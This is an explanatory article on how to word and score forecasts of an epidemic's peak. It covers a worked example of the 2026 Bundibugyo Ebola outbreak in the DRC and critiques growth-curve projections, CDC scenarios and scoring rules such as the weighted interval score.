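In China and Italy, forecasters made their predictions after strict lockdowns had begun. New cases peaked 12 days after the Wuhan lockdown, excluding the jump caused by the new case definition, and 10 to 19 days after Italy's, depending on the dating method. A lockdown reduces infections quickly, and reported cases fall about a week and a half later because of the time taken by incubation and testing. Anyone who assumed that the lockdown would work could have predicted a peak about two weeks after it began without fitting a curve.

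It was hard to know in advance whether a forecast peak would arrive. In Spain, the same slowdown was compatible with either a peak or a continued rise in cases. These studies tested their methods only on epidemics that did peak, so they can't show that the methods distinguish a slowdown from a peak. A growth curve that always predicts a peak would do well in such a test. A fairer test would include places where cases slowed and then kept rising.

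The evidence therefore suggests that once a strong intervention is in force and growth has slowed sharply, a forecaster can often say that the peak is probably days or weeks away. Peaks in active cases, intensive care and deaths are easier to date than the peak in new cases because they come after it.

### How to word a peak forecast

A forecast of an epidemic's peak should state which series it covers (new cases, active cases or deaths), whether it counts cases by onset or report date, and the last date of the data. Otherwise two different peak dates can both turn out to be right, as with Zhong's forecasts.

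A forecast should give the probability that the peak has passed. This differs from the probability that cases are falling now, because they may fall for two weeks and then climb to a new high. To make the forecast checkable, the modeller can give the probability that, for example, the seven-day average will stay below its highest value so far for the next eight weeks. The modeller can estimate this by simulating many possible futures, including some in which transmission rises again, and counting the share in which the average stays below its earlier maximum.

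**Include "no peak" among the dates.** Take the example of 5% growth with c = 0.0010 and a variance five times the mean. The standard error of c is 0.0007, and the possible values of c translate into these probabilities:

| New cases peak | Probability |
|---|---|
| Within 14 days | 14% |
| In 15 to 28 days | 42% |
| In 29 to 56 days | 22% |
| Not within 56 days | 22% |

A single date, such as "25 days from now", would leave out the last row, and so would a range calculated only from the simulations that contain a peak. Castro and colleagues plotted their possible peak dates this way but printed the 26% probability of a peak alongside. Without that figure, a reader would have seen a neat distribution of dates and not known that a peak was unlikely under the model.

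The late peak dates matter most to anyone preparing for a large outbreak because they come with the highest peaks. Mike Tildesley, a disease modeller at the University of Warwick, told Kelland and Steenhuysen that planners should look at the worst case as well as the average peak time.

To show how much the training window matters, the modeller should repeat the calculation for several windows and publish the lowest and highest probabilities. Averaging the probabilities is safer than averaging the dates, because a window that gives no peak has no date and would drop out of the average.

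A modeller who assumes that current measures will stay in place should say so in the same sentence as the forecast number. If the modeller instead assumes that schools will close next week, or that transmission will keep falling, the result is a scenario projection and should be labelled as one in its heading.

For the invented example, with data up to 30 June, a suitable statement would be: "If current restrictions stay in place, there is a 56% chance that new cases by onset date will peak by 28 July, and a 22% chance that they will not have peaked by 25 August. Other training windows put the first figure between 35% and 70%."

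## A worked example: the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo

The DRC declared its Ebola outbreak on 15 May 2026. Since then the national public health institute, INSP, has published almost daily situation reports giving the cumulative number of laboratory-confirmed cases. Dividing the increase between two reports by the number of days between them gives the average number of new confirmed cases per day.

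The table's totals up to 14 July come from *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections*, which compiled them from the INSP reports. The 30 July total comes from *Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Updates* (Langtree, 2026), a digest of WHO bulletins. The 8 August total comes from Global.health (2026), a project that tracks outbreak data, and the 15 August total from *Beyond Ebola Virus in the Largest Documented Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak* (2026). The 22 August total comes from *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026), published by ESCMID, a European society of infection specialists. The last three totals come from WHO bulletins for 26 August (WHO, 2026), 17 November (WHO, 2026) and 2 December (*Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026).

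| Period | Confirmed cases at the end | New cases per day |
|---|---|---|
| 8–30 June | 1,406 | 37 |
| 30 June–14 July | 2,073 | 48 |
| 14–30 July | 3,605 | 96 |
| 30 July–8 August | 4,294 | 77 |
| 8–15 August | 4,945 | 93 |
| 15–22 August | 5,514 | 81 |
| 22–26 August | 5,794 | 70 |
| 26 August–17 November | 11,613 | 70 |
| 17 November–2 December | 12,550 | 62 |

The daily rate varied around the autumn average of 70 cases. Outbreak Observatory's *Ebola* (2026) reported faster growth in early October and a slight slowdown in the week to 15 October. In the week of 8 to 14 November, the DRC added 456 cases, or 65 a day, according to Global.health's *Ebola BVD* (2026). WHO's December bulletin still described transmission as "high and sustained".

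### Two candidate peaks

The highest daily count, 127, came in late July, but the highest weekly total published that summer came in mid-August. Langtree gives 567 cases for epidemiological week 30, in late July, a record at the time. WHO AFRO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), a weekly report from WHO's regional office for Africa, gives 640 for the week to 16 August, up from 579 the week before. The government's announced peak, in the third week of August, therefore fits the weekly totals better than the daily counts.

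Database corrections affected both periods. On 22 July, INSP merged harmonised provincial records into the national total, which raised it by more than the day's new cases. Global.health notes that INSP released no reports for 28 and 29 July. The reports of 6 to 9 August omitted figures for individual health zones, and when these returned on 10 August, the harmonised data produced another apparent increase. The July correction may be why the total rose by 96 a day in the second half of July although week 30 averaged only 81.

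Whichever date is right, no sustained fall followed. The count fell from 91 a day in the week to 16 August to 62 a day in late November, a halving time of about six months. Under UKHSA's convention, that would count as flat. By 2 December, 56% of all confirmed cases had come after 22 August, so a hospital that took "peaked" to mean "nearly over" would have been badly unprepared.

### Curves fitted to the data up to 14 July

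*Rapid Geographic Expansion* is the most detailed published attempt to extend the curve. It fitted growth curves to 21 cumulative totals, the last from 14 July. The first version, posted in August, divided the outbreak into three phases in which the cumulative total grew by 7.8%, 3.6% and 2.8% a day. The doubling time lengthened from 8.9 days to 19.5 and then 25.1, which the paper described as a 64% reduction in the growth rate.

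But the percentage growth of a cumulative total falls even if the daily count stays the same. At a constant 37 cases a day, the total would have grown by 6.2% a day on 8 June, when it stood at 598, and by 2.6% a day on 30 June, when it stood at 1,406. Daily cases were about 30% higher in the first half of July than in most of June, so the outbreak was speeding up while its doubling time lengthened. The version published on 6 October dropped the three phases and warned that slower proportional growth does not prove control. In September, Infection Control Today had called the doubling time the most reliable of its indicators because it requires no modelling.

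The paper then compared four curves by their AICc, a version of the AIC for small samples, and by the BIC, a similar criterion with a heavier penalty for extra parameters. The Gompertz curve had the lowest, and therefore best, score on both. Its AICc was 218, against 222 for the Richards curve, 239 for the logistic and 271 for the exponential.

The paper doesn't give peak dates, but the fitted parameters imply them. The logistic curve peaks on 25 June at 47 cases a day and the Gompertz curve a day later at 44, so both put the peak in the past. For 14 July, the logistic curve gives 28 cases a day and the Gompertz curve 38, although the actual average over the previous fortnight was 48. A month later, the logistic curve gives about 4 cases a day and the Gompertz curve about 19, while the DRC was confirming about 90.

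This result depended heavily on a limit in the Richards fit, which kept the shape parameter from falling below 0.01 to exclude implausible solutions. The best value landed exactly on that limit, where the curve is almost identical to the Gompertz. Without the limit, the parameter went to about −0.66, the typical error fell from 34 cases to 19, and the AICc was about 197, some 21 points better than the Gompertz curve's. This best-fitting curve had a final total of more than 24,000 cases and put the peak at about 20% of that total, or roughly 4,700 cases, so its peak was still to come.

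The paper concludes from the unconstrained fit that data up to 14 July are not enough to determine the epidemic's final size. They are not enough to date the peak either, because relaxing one limit moved the peak from late June to some time after the data ended.

### The projections and what happened

The paper extended the logistic and Gompertz curves to 14 January 2027. It added a third projection that continued the previous two weeks' average of 47.6 cases a day. The figures changed between the two versions, although the data did not.

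| Projection | Mid-August, first version | Mid-August, published version | 14 January 2027, first version | 14 January 2027, published version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2,535 | 2,388 | 2,624 | 2,435 |
| Gompertz | 3,031 | 2,898 | 3,942 | 3,508 |
| 47.6 cases a day | 3,502 | 3,550 | 10,839 | 10,839 |
| Reported | 4,945 (15 August) | 4,945 (15 August) | 12,550 by 2 December | 12,550 by 2 December |

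The published one-month projections of cumulative cases were too low by 52% for the logistic curve, 41% for the Gompertz curve and 28% for the constant rate. These percentages understate the errors, as percentages of a cumulative total usually do, because the total includes cases already counted when the projections were made. Of the 2,872 cases that the DRC added by 15 August, the logistic curve had predicted 11%, the Gompertz curve 29% and the constant rate 51%.

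The longer projections also soon proved too low. The count passed the published Gompertz figure for January within 16 days of the last data point. By 7 November it had reached the January total from the constant-rate projection, the highest of the three.

In the paper's own rolling-origin test, the Gompertz curve had already underpredicted the total for 14 July. Refitted to data ending on 22 June, 27 June, 3 July and 8 July, it gave totals that were too low by 27.0%, 21.9%, 12.2% and 5.6%, respectively. The shrinking errors may not mean the model was improving, because the forecast horizon also fell from 22 days to 6. The table counts only the cases still to come after each date, for the three dates with a published starting total.

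| Data up to | Days ahead | New cases predicted | New cases reported | Share predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | 17 | 346 | 799 | 43% |
| 3 July | 11 | 292 | 545 | 54% |
| 8 July | 6 | 164 | 281 | 58% |

The 5.6% error in the total was thus a 42% underestimate of new cases over the next six days. The paper rightly points out that the four checks share a target date and most of their data, so they count as fewer than four independent failures. However, the curves fitted to all the data were already 49 and 81 cases below the actual total on the day the forecast began.

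The uncertainty ranges were also too low. The first version gave the Gompertz projection for January a 95% interval of 3,519 to 4,668, calculated by refitting the curve to reshuffled errors. A Bayesian fit of the same curve, which allowed for overdispersed counts, gave 1,948 to 2,839. The intervals do not overlap, and the outbreak had passed the upper limit of both by 15 August, three days before the first version appeared online. The published version leaves out the Bayesian result on the grounds that it did not alter any conclusion.

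The authors called all these figures conditional planning scenarios and warned against treating them as upper limits. That description is fair for the constant-rate projection, which rests on an assumption anyone can check, but it fits the two curves less well. The first version labelled the logistic projection "rapid containment", but nothing in the fit represents containment, since its only inputs are past case totals and a formula that must level off. The published version used the more accurate name "logistic saturation" and described the August totals as an opportunity for outside validation.

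### Four starting dates for the same forecast

Suppose a forecaster on 26 August wanted to know where the outbreak would stand on 17 November. The simplest method is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the daily averages in the first table, weighting each by its number of days, and extend it. The next table shows the results for four windows that all end on 26 August. The implied Rt is based on an interval of 15 days between a case and the cases it causes, about the figure from the West African epidemic of 2014.

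| Window starts | Daily trend | Implied Rt | New cases per day on 17 November | Total on 17 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | +1.5% | 1.25 | 370 | 23,500 |
| 30 July | −0.2% | 0.97 | 67 | 11,800 |
| 8 August | −2.2% | 0.72 | 11 | 8,400 |
| 15 August | −2.7% | 0.66 | 7 | 8,000 |
| Reported | – | – | About 65 | 11,613 |

If the training window starts in early June, the forecast shows cases continuing to double every seven weeks. If it starts on 30 July, the forecast shows a plateau, and if it starts in mid-August, the forecast shows an outbreak close to its end. Moving the start by nine days, from 30 July to 8 August, cuts the forecast for 17 November from 67 cases a day to 11.

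The forecast from the window starting on 30 July came within 2% of the actual total, but on 26 August the forecaster had no good reason to prefer that window. The counts had looked stable since 30 July, but choosing a window for the same reason in June had led to a forecast far below the July counts. A forecaster who believed the government's announcement would have started the window in mid-August and made the largest error about the decline. Statistical noise alone was reason to avoid this. If the variance of the daily counts was five times their mean, the 95% interval for the trend since 8 August ran from a fall of 4.4% a day to no change.

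### What the Rt estimates could show

Infection Control Today's 14-day estimate of Rt was between 1.25 and 1.32 from mid-June to mid-July and averaged 1.68 in the second half of July. Its highest value was 1.96. The estimate averaged 1.00 over the last two weeks of August, ranging from 0.90 to 1.12, and 0.92 over the last week of the month.

The June and July figures are useful in hindsight because they show growth while the daily count still looked flat. The late August figures are less informative because a two-week average puts the outbreak at the threshold and a one-week average puts it below. According to the article, the choice of window can change the apparent direction of the outbreak, and it was premature to conclude that transmission had started to fall.

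The July figures may also partly reflect the correction of 22 July. An estimate of Rt divides recent cases by the number that earlier cases would produce if each infected one other person. Old cases added to the total on one day inflate the numerator for as long as the window includes that day, here until 4 August. Over the following weeks, they count as sources of infection and inflate the denominator, which lowers Rt. A single correction can therefore produce both a surge in late July and part of the apparent improvement in August. The size of the effect depends on how many of the added cases were old, which INSP's total for the day does not show.

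### Short-term forecasts and a crowd forecast

Epidemiology groups mostly avoided dating the peak. Epiforecasts, a group that includes modellers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, built a renewal model that fits suspected cases, confirmed cases, deaths and exported cases together. Epiforecasts' *BVDOutbreakSize* (2026) describes a live analysis that the group reran as new data arrived, with forecasts only one week ahead. Each release includes its data, so anyone can compare a forecast with the count that followed. In mid-June, when laboratories had confirmed 782 cases, the estimate of total infections ran from 2,321 to 8,011, a range too wide for a peak date to mean much.

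The forecasting site Metaculus provides a cruder record that is easy to score. Metaculus' *How many deaths will be attributed to the 2026 Ebola Bundibugyo outbreak* (2026) shows that forecasters expected 187 deaths by 31 May, while the reported number was 301. In early June, the forecast on a related question was 1,442 confirmed cases by 1 September and 3,680 by the end of the outbreak. The DRC passed the first number by 3 July and the second by 8 August. These forecasts were too low even though no growth curve forced them to level off.

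### The CDC's scenarios

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) instead projected how large the outbreak would be by 22 August if responders isolated a given share of patients. The projections appeared on 5 June in *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026).

Their model starts with one infected person, who infects a random number of others, each of whom does the same. They kept 500 simulated outbreaks that had reached 50 deaths by 24 May, and did the same for 100 and 200 deaths because the true number was unknown. From 24 May, a chosen share of simulated patients entered isolation, on average two days after symptoms began, and infected nobody afterwards. Without isolation, each case infected about 2.5 others. Multiplying 2.5 by the share of patients not isolated gives a rough reproduction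 number for each scenario, which leaves out infections that isolated patients caused before isolation.

| Patients isolated | Approximate reproduction number | Simulations with 20,000 cases or more by 22 August |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 65% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 17% |
| 70% | 0.8 | 1% |
| 95% | 0.1 | 0% |

These figures assume 50 deaths by 24 May. With 200 deaths, 42% of simulations reached 10,000 cases even if responders isolated 70% of patients, compared with 6% in the main analysis. The projections therefore depended heavily on the number of undetected deaths in May.

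Jason Asher, who leads the CDC's forecasting work, told reporters that the models were "not a forecast" but "a planning tool", according to The Express Tribune's *US warns Ebola outbreak on scale of largest 'is possible'* (2026). Press coverage partly kept this distinction. *Ebola could top 10,000 cases by late August without stronger response* (Omollo, 2026) included the condition in its headline, but set the projection beside the 1,759 cases confirmed at the time, as if both measured the same thing.

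The model's totals include both confirmed and unconfirmed cases. On 22 August the DRC had 5,514 confirmed cases. If laboratories had missed less than 45% of all cases, the true total was below 10,000, and if they had missed more than about 72%, it was above 20,000. Estimates of the true total from May and June ranged from little more than the reported number of cases to ten times as many, so the confirmed count is not enough to determine which scenario came closest.

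The share of patients isolated is also uncertain, but the evidence suggests it was well short of 70%. Nearly half of confirmed patients died, and about 60% of those deaths in August happened at home, according to Infection Control Today. At least three in ten confirmed patients were therefore never isolated, nor were undetected patients. Many others presumably reached a treatment centre more than two days after falling ill.

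If isolation was that poor, the CDC's model would usually have produced a larger outbreak than the confirmed count shows. In June, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control's (ECDC) *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026) had suggested one reason, that the model's reproduction number of 2.51 was high compared with the 1.37 estimated from the DRC's 2012 outbreak of the same virus. Responders must isolate about 60% of patients to stop growth if the number is 2.51, but only about 27% if it is 1.37. ECDC also noted that the model left out people's own precautions, such as avoiding contact with the sick, an omission Mooring and colleagues had acknowledged.

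These weaknesses are serious, but they are in stated assumptions that new data can correct. Responders could also use the scenarios to work out how many patients they needed to isolate. The growth curves fitted in July could not guide them this way, because no quantity in the curves corresponds to anything a health worker does.

### Bad extrapolation, more testing or more transmission

The Gompertz projection for mid-August was 2,047 cases too low. Part of the error came from the curve and part from events after 14 July. Simpler forecasts from the same data help separate the two.

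If cases had continued at 47.6 a day, the total on 15 August would have been 3,550, so the decline built into the Gompertz curve accounts for about 650 of the missing cases. But daily cases were already rising, from an average of 37 between 8 and 30 June to 48 over the following two weeks, or 1.4% a day. Had the growth continued, the total would have been about 4,200. Ignoring that growth accounts for roughly another 670 missing cases, and the earlier trend does not explain the remaining 730 or so.

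By this reckoning, almost two-thirds of the error was visible in the data when the forecast began. The estimate is rough, because with a variance five times the mean, the growth rate could have been between 0.2% and 2.7% a day. A forecaster using daily counts could therefore have given a range of 3,700 to 5,000 for the 15 August total, which just includes the actual 4,945.

The remaining cases could reflect more testing, corrections to the database or faster transmission. Testing clearly shaped the counts early on. *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*

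 reports that the share of confirmed patients who had died fell from 50% on 15 May to 7.8% on 19 May as testing expanded. The same paper cautions that laboratory throughput and backlogs influenced both numbers. In late August, WHO attributed part of the latest increase to wider surveillance, better laboratories and backlogs, but the sustained rise to continued transmission.

The deaths support WHO's reading. If wider testing had mainly been finding milder cases, the share of confirmed patients who died should have fallen, as it did in May. Instead it rose from 38% on 14 July to 44% on 30 July and 48% on 26 August. This evidence is not conclusive, because deaths lag behind cases and laboratories were also testing many people after death, which raises the share.

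There were also reasons for transmission to increase. The number of affected health zones grew from 45 on 14 July to 60 on 26 August. Health Policy Watch reported that health workers had gone on strike repeatedly since July over unpaid wages, and that attacks had killed eight of them by 22 August. Strikes can leave samples untested and patients at home, where they infect others, so a strike could raise transmission and lower the reported case count in the same week.

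Confirmed totals alone are not enough to divide the remaining 730 cases between these causes. That would also require the number of samples tested each day and the dates on which patients fell ill, so that old cases added on 22 July could be counted in the weeks when they began.

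## Scoring forecasts of a turning point

Anyone could check the July projections for the DRC against later counts, because the paper printed its projected totals and the date of its last data point. But one outbreak is weak evidence about a method, so judging one requires many forecasts made under the same rules, including those made when no peak was near.

### Setting up the test

The modeller should save every forecast on the day it is issued, with its forecast origin, ranges and assumptions, where nobody can change it later. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a public archive to which research groups sent weekly forecasts in a common format, began doing this in April 2020. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) could therefore score 28 models over 79 weeks and 55 locations. Saving the assumptions matters because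 a projection deserves a score only if its conditions held. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* (Manley, Bayley and colleagues, 2024) scored English COVID-19 projections that assumed no change in policy. Scoring them was justifiable because England had almost no legal restrictions during the study period.

Tests run afterwards should use the counts available on the date of each forecast, without later revisions. On 15 February 2021, Ohio's data contained a large spike in reported deaths, but a week later those deaths were spread over earlier dates. A model tested on the later version would not be given the spike. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, warn that such a test is not a reliable guide to how a method would have done in real time. The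 database described in *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* can return each series "as of" a past date. New Zealand's modellers had only one final dataset for the seasons before 2025, so they could not correct their forecasts for revisions still to come, according to *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand*. In a new outbreak, saving a dated copy of each day's table is enough to keep the record these tests need.

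The modeller then runs a rolling-origin test, repeating every step at each origin, including cleaning the counts and choosing the window and the curve, with only the data available at that time. If the modeller chose a 28-day window after seeing the whole series, the forecasts still depend on later data, even when the curve is refitted at each origin. Ray and colleagues fixed their methods by 3 May 2021, left them unchanged until March 2022, and told readers to treat a later experiment with caution. Ten forecasts made before one peak count as far fewer than ten tests, and the same applies to the four checks on the DRC projections. The number of separate peaks and plateaus therefore matters more than the number of forecasts.

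Each score needs a baseline for comparison. The Hub's baseline uses last week's count as its central forecast at every horizon, with ranges that widen as the horizon lengthens. The ranges come from past weekly changes, each counted once as a rise and once as a fall, so the baseline favors neither direction. Dividing a model's average score by the baseline's gives a relative score, and a value below 1 means the model did better. The Hub compares models only on forecasts they have in common, so a team can't gain by skipping difficult weeks. Relative scores from different papers may not be comparable because the papers can use different baselines. *EpiFlow* (2026), for example, uses an ARIMA model.

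The results should be split by horizon, because errors grow with the horizon and the longest horizons can dominate an average. They should also be split by phase of the epidemic, because an average over all weeks can partly conceal poor forecasts in one phase. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, the 95% prediction intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes while cases were growing in three large waves.

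### The weighted interval score

An error in the central forecast ignores the ranges. The interval score adds them. For a range from l to u with nominal coverage 1 − α, and an outcome y, it is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearest end of the range, if y lies outside it)

A narrow range scores well unless the outcome falls outside it, and the penalty for a miss is heavier for a 95% range than for a 50% range. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines K such ranges with the median forecast, m:

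WIS = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½)

The DRC's highest daily count was 127. The table shows scores for two invented forecasts for that day, each with a median and one 90% range, so K = 1 and α = 0.1.

| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 80 | 110 |
| 90% range | 60–100 | 60–180 |
| Error of the median | 47 | 17 |
| Width of the range | 40 | 120 |
| Penalty for a miss | 20 × 27 = 540 | 0 |
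| Interval score | 580 | 120 |
| WIS | (23.5 + 29) / 1.5 = 35 | (8.5 + 6) / 1.5 = 9.7 |

Forecast B scores better, although its range is three times as wide. If the count had been 85, A would have scored 3.0 and B 12.3. Widening B's range further would not have improved its score, since a range of 0 to 400 with the same median scores 19 for a count of 127.

The WIS is in the same units as the data, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the absolute error. It is also a proper score, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, as Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) explain in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. The Hub used 11 ranges, from 10% to 98%, for deaths, and *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses the same set. Some papers divide by K + 1 and double the weights,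 which gives 52.5 and 14.5 for the two forecasts above, so scores calculated with different formulas can't be compared directly.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall within the forecast ranges. If 90% ranges contain only 60% of outcomes, the forecaster is overconfident. Manley and colleagues calculated coverage separately for each horizon from 1 to 21 days, which shows whether the ranges widen fast enough as the horizon lengthens.

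Coverage is easy to misread. A 90% range that contains the outcome in 45 ordinary weeks and misses it in all five weeks around the peak has exactly 90% coverage. A forecaster could also reach 90% by making nine ranges in ten absurdly wide and the tenth absurdly narrow, so coverage should be reported with the average width. Coverage is also noisy in small tests. Even a perfectly calibrated method's 90% ranges will contain 15 or fewer of 20 independent outcomes about 4% of the time, and forecasts from successive weeks are not independent.

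### Scoring on the logarithmic scale

Because the WIS is in units of cases, weeks with many cases dominate the average. If the modeller takes the logarithm of the forecasts and the outcomes before scoring, the score measures relative error instead. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) show in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* that it also measures error in the growth rate, because the logarithmic error of a forecast t days ahead is t times the error in the average growth rate over those days.

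| Week | Forecast | Actual | Error in cases | Error on the logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a wave | 20 | 40 | 20 | 0.69 |
| Just after the peak | 400 | 300 | 100 | 0.29 |

When errors are measured in case counts, the penalty for the missed downturn is five times the penalty for the missed rise. On the logarithmic scale, the penalty for the missed rise is 2.4 times the penalty for the missed downturn. When Bosse and colleagues rescored forecasts from the European counterpart of the Hub this way, the ranking of models changed, and one that had often overshot moved up.

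Whether errors are measured in cases or in logarithms affects how much a test of turning points penalises overshoot. Errors in cases are more relevant to a hospital planning beds, while errors in logarithms show how well the model predicted the change in growth. Bosse and colleagues recommend using both. They also warn against taking the logarithm of the finished score, because the result is no longer a proper score and overconfident models can do best. Zero has no logarithm, so modellers usually add 1 to every count and forecast, which distorts the scores of districts with only a few cases a day.

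### What counts as a peak

Measuring errors in a forecast peak's date and height requires a definition of the peak. Tabataba, Chakraborty and colleagues (2017), in *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts*, use the week with the most new infections in a season. A new disease has no season, so Bracher and colleagues suggest forecasting the highest weekly count within a moving window, such as the next eight weeks. That number always exists and is useful for planning hospital beds, but if the highest week is the last one in the window, cases may still be rising.

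To score a turning point, the modeller also needs a rule for what counts as a sustained fall. One option is to call a week a peak if it has the highest count so far and the average over the following three months is lower by a set percentage. The DRC averaged 91 cases a day in the week to 16 August 2026 and 71 a day over the next three months, a fall of 22%. A 20% threshold therefore gives a peak in mid-August, while a 30% threshold gives no peak. Since neither threshold is the correct one, the modeller should choose a rule before seeing the results and also report the scores under at least one other.

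The highest daily count is a poor target for forecasts because it depends partly on chance. If the expected count stays at 100 cases a day for two weeks and the variance is five times the mean, the highest of the 14 counts will average about 138. A forecast of 100 would then look 28% too low, and the date of the highest count would be close to random within the two weeks. Using weekly totals reduces both problems.

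Scoring also needs a rule for seasons with two peaks. In the United States, the proportion of doctor visits for flu-like illness peaked suddenly around Christmas 2013, partly because visits for other reasons fell. The method in *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework* (2014) matched this season to 2006–2007, when a larger peak in February followed a holiday peak, and kept predicting another peak until late in the season. Whether those forecasts were wrong about the main peak or about a smaller second one depends on how the peak is defined.

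### Measures aimed at the peak

The date error is the predicted date minus the observed date, in days or weeks. Percentages make no sense here, since a forecast two weeks late is off by 20% if the true peak was in week 10 but by 5% if it was in week 40. Averages should use the absolute error, because otherwise a forecast ten weeks early and one ten weeks late average to zero. The modeller should also report how many forecasts gave no peak, since these drop out of the average. When Tabataba and colleagues ranked six methods by their error in the peak's timing in one US region, two methods led for the first eight weeks of the season and a different one for the next seven, which a single ranking would have hidden.

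The error in a forecast of peak height works best as a ratio of predicted to observed weekly cases, so that large and small places count equally. A forecast of 600 cases for a peak of 480 is 25% too high.

If a forecast gives a probability for each possible week, the simplest score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The forecast in the 5% growth example gave 42% to a peak in 15 to 28 days and 22% to no peak within 56 days. It scores −0.87 if the first happens and −1.51 if the second does. A forecaster who put all the probability on 15 to 28 days would score 0, the best possible, in the first case and minus infinity in the second.

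FluSight, the US government's influenza forecasting contest, used to give credit for probability placed on neighbouring weeks as well as on the correct one. This rewards false confidence. A forecaster who believes the peak has a 25%, 50% and 25% chance of falling in weeks 5, 6 and 7 does better by putting 100% on week 6, because with a tolerance of one week that forecast gets full credit in all three cases. The ranked probability score gives partial credit for near misses without this flaw, by comparing the cumulative probabilities week by week with the outcome.

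The simplest check of direction is whether the forecast rose when cases rose and fell when they fell. *Shape-based Evaluation of Epidemic Forecasts* (Srivastava, Singh and Lee, 2022) uses a more detailed check, comparing each four-week forecast and its outcome with six shapes, including a surge, an approaching peak and a flat line. A score of 1 means the forecast and outcome resemble the shapes in the same proportions, and −1 means they are opposites. The Hub's combined forecast of cases scored 0.45 while trends continued and −0.025 when they changed.

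### How a low average error can hide a missed peak

The next table compares two invented forecasts after a week with 100 cases.

| Week | Actual | No change | Forecast with a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 | 130 | 100 | 170 |
| 3 | 110 | 100 | 150 |
| 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Average error | – | 20 | 30 |

The forecast with a peak predicts the right peak week and the right direction of change throughout, but its values are too high. The flat forecast gives no information about the peak, yet it has a lower average error, including on the logarithmic scale (0.19 versus 0.24).

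The same thing happens with real data. *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting* reports both kinds of error for flu-like illness in one US region. The table lists five of its models in order of root-mean-square error (RMSE), an average that gives extra weight to large misses. For the peak's date and height, a plus sign means the forecast was too late or too high.

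| Model | RMSE | Error in peak week | Error in peak height |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpiNode, the paper's own model | 0.0093 | 0 | −0.018 |
| KAN-ODEs | 0.0209 | +28 | −0.055 |
| ARIMA | 0.0216 | +28 | −0.057 |
| LSTM | 0.0224 | +3 | −0.038 |
| EINN-SEIRm | 0.0425 | +3 | −0.018 |

KAN-ODEs had the second-lowest RMSE in the paper's comparison table but put the peak 28 weeks late. Four other models were off by exactly the same 28 weeks, probably because their forecasts were so flat that the highest point was the last week of the test. EINN-SEIRm had the highest RMSE but predicted the peak better than KAN-ODEs on both measures. Its peak date is less reliable than it looks, though, because repeated runs varied by about 13 weeks. The test covers a single peak, so it shows that RMSE and peak error can rank models differently, but it is much weaker evidence about which model is best.

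### Selecting by outcome, and false alarms

Testing forecasts only around peaks, which are known only afterwards, favours models that always predict a peak. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. One forecaster knew the true average for each case, and another added 2.5 to it. Over all cases, their average errors were 0.64 and 2.51. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, they were 1.35 and 1.16, so the biased forecaster did better. Very high outcomes are partly due to unpredictable chance, so a forecast that is always too high tends to be closer to them.

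For turning points, the equivalent is a model that always predicts a peak, as growth curves do. In a hypothetical test of this model on 100 occasions when growth had slowed, cases peaked within four weeks on 40 and stayed level or rose again on the other 60. A second model predicts a peak only some of the time.

| | Always predicts a peak | Sometimes predicts a peak |
|---|---|---|
| Peaks predicted, out of 40 | 40 | 30 |
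| False alarms, out of 60 | 60 | 15 |
| Share of predicted peaks that came | 40% | 67% |
| Correct forecasts, out of 100 | 40 | 75 |

A test restricted to the 40 peaks would rank the first model higher. The tests on China and Italy in 2020 had this design.

Scoring only the occasions when a peak came is also misleading when forecasts are probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the peak came and 0 if it didn't. At the 40 peaks, a forecaster who always gives 100% scores a perfect 0, and one who always gives 40% scores 0.36. Over all 100 occasions, the first scores 0.60 and the second 0.24. Always giving 40% is also a sensible baseline for peak forecasts, because it uses only how often past slowdowns ended in a peak.

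*Forecasting Seasonal Peaks of Pediatric Respiratory Infections Using an Alert-Based Model* (2026) scored its forecasts for hospitals in Santiago, Chile, at times counted back from the observed peak. It reports that the forecasts gave useful warning of the peak date at least two weeks ahead in every hospital. Counting back from the observed peak is less of a problem here than in a new epidemic, because these infections peak every year and only the timing is uncertain.

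In *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025) added a factor to standard models that lowers forecasts as predicted cases accumulate, so every forecast eventually peaks. Average errors for US COVID-19 hospital admissions fell by 21% during the largest wave, which they picked afterwards, and by 10% over all dates. The improvement over all dates shows that the gain was not just an effect of picking that wave. But roughly half of the overall improvement came from that wave, which covered about 9 of 153 weekly forecast dates, because errors in admissions are largest when admissions are high.

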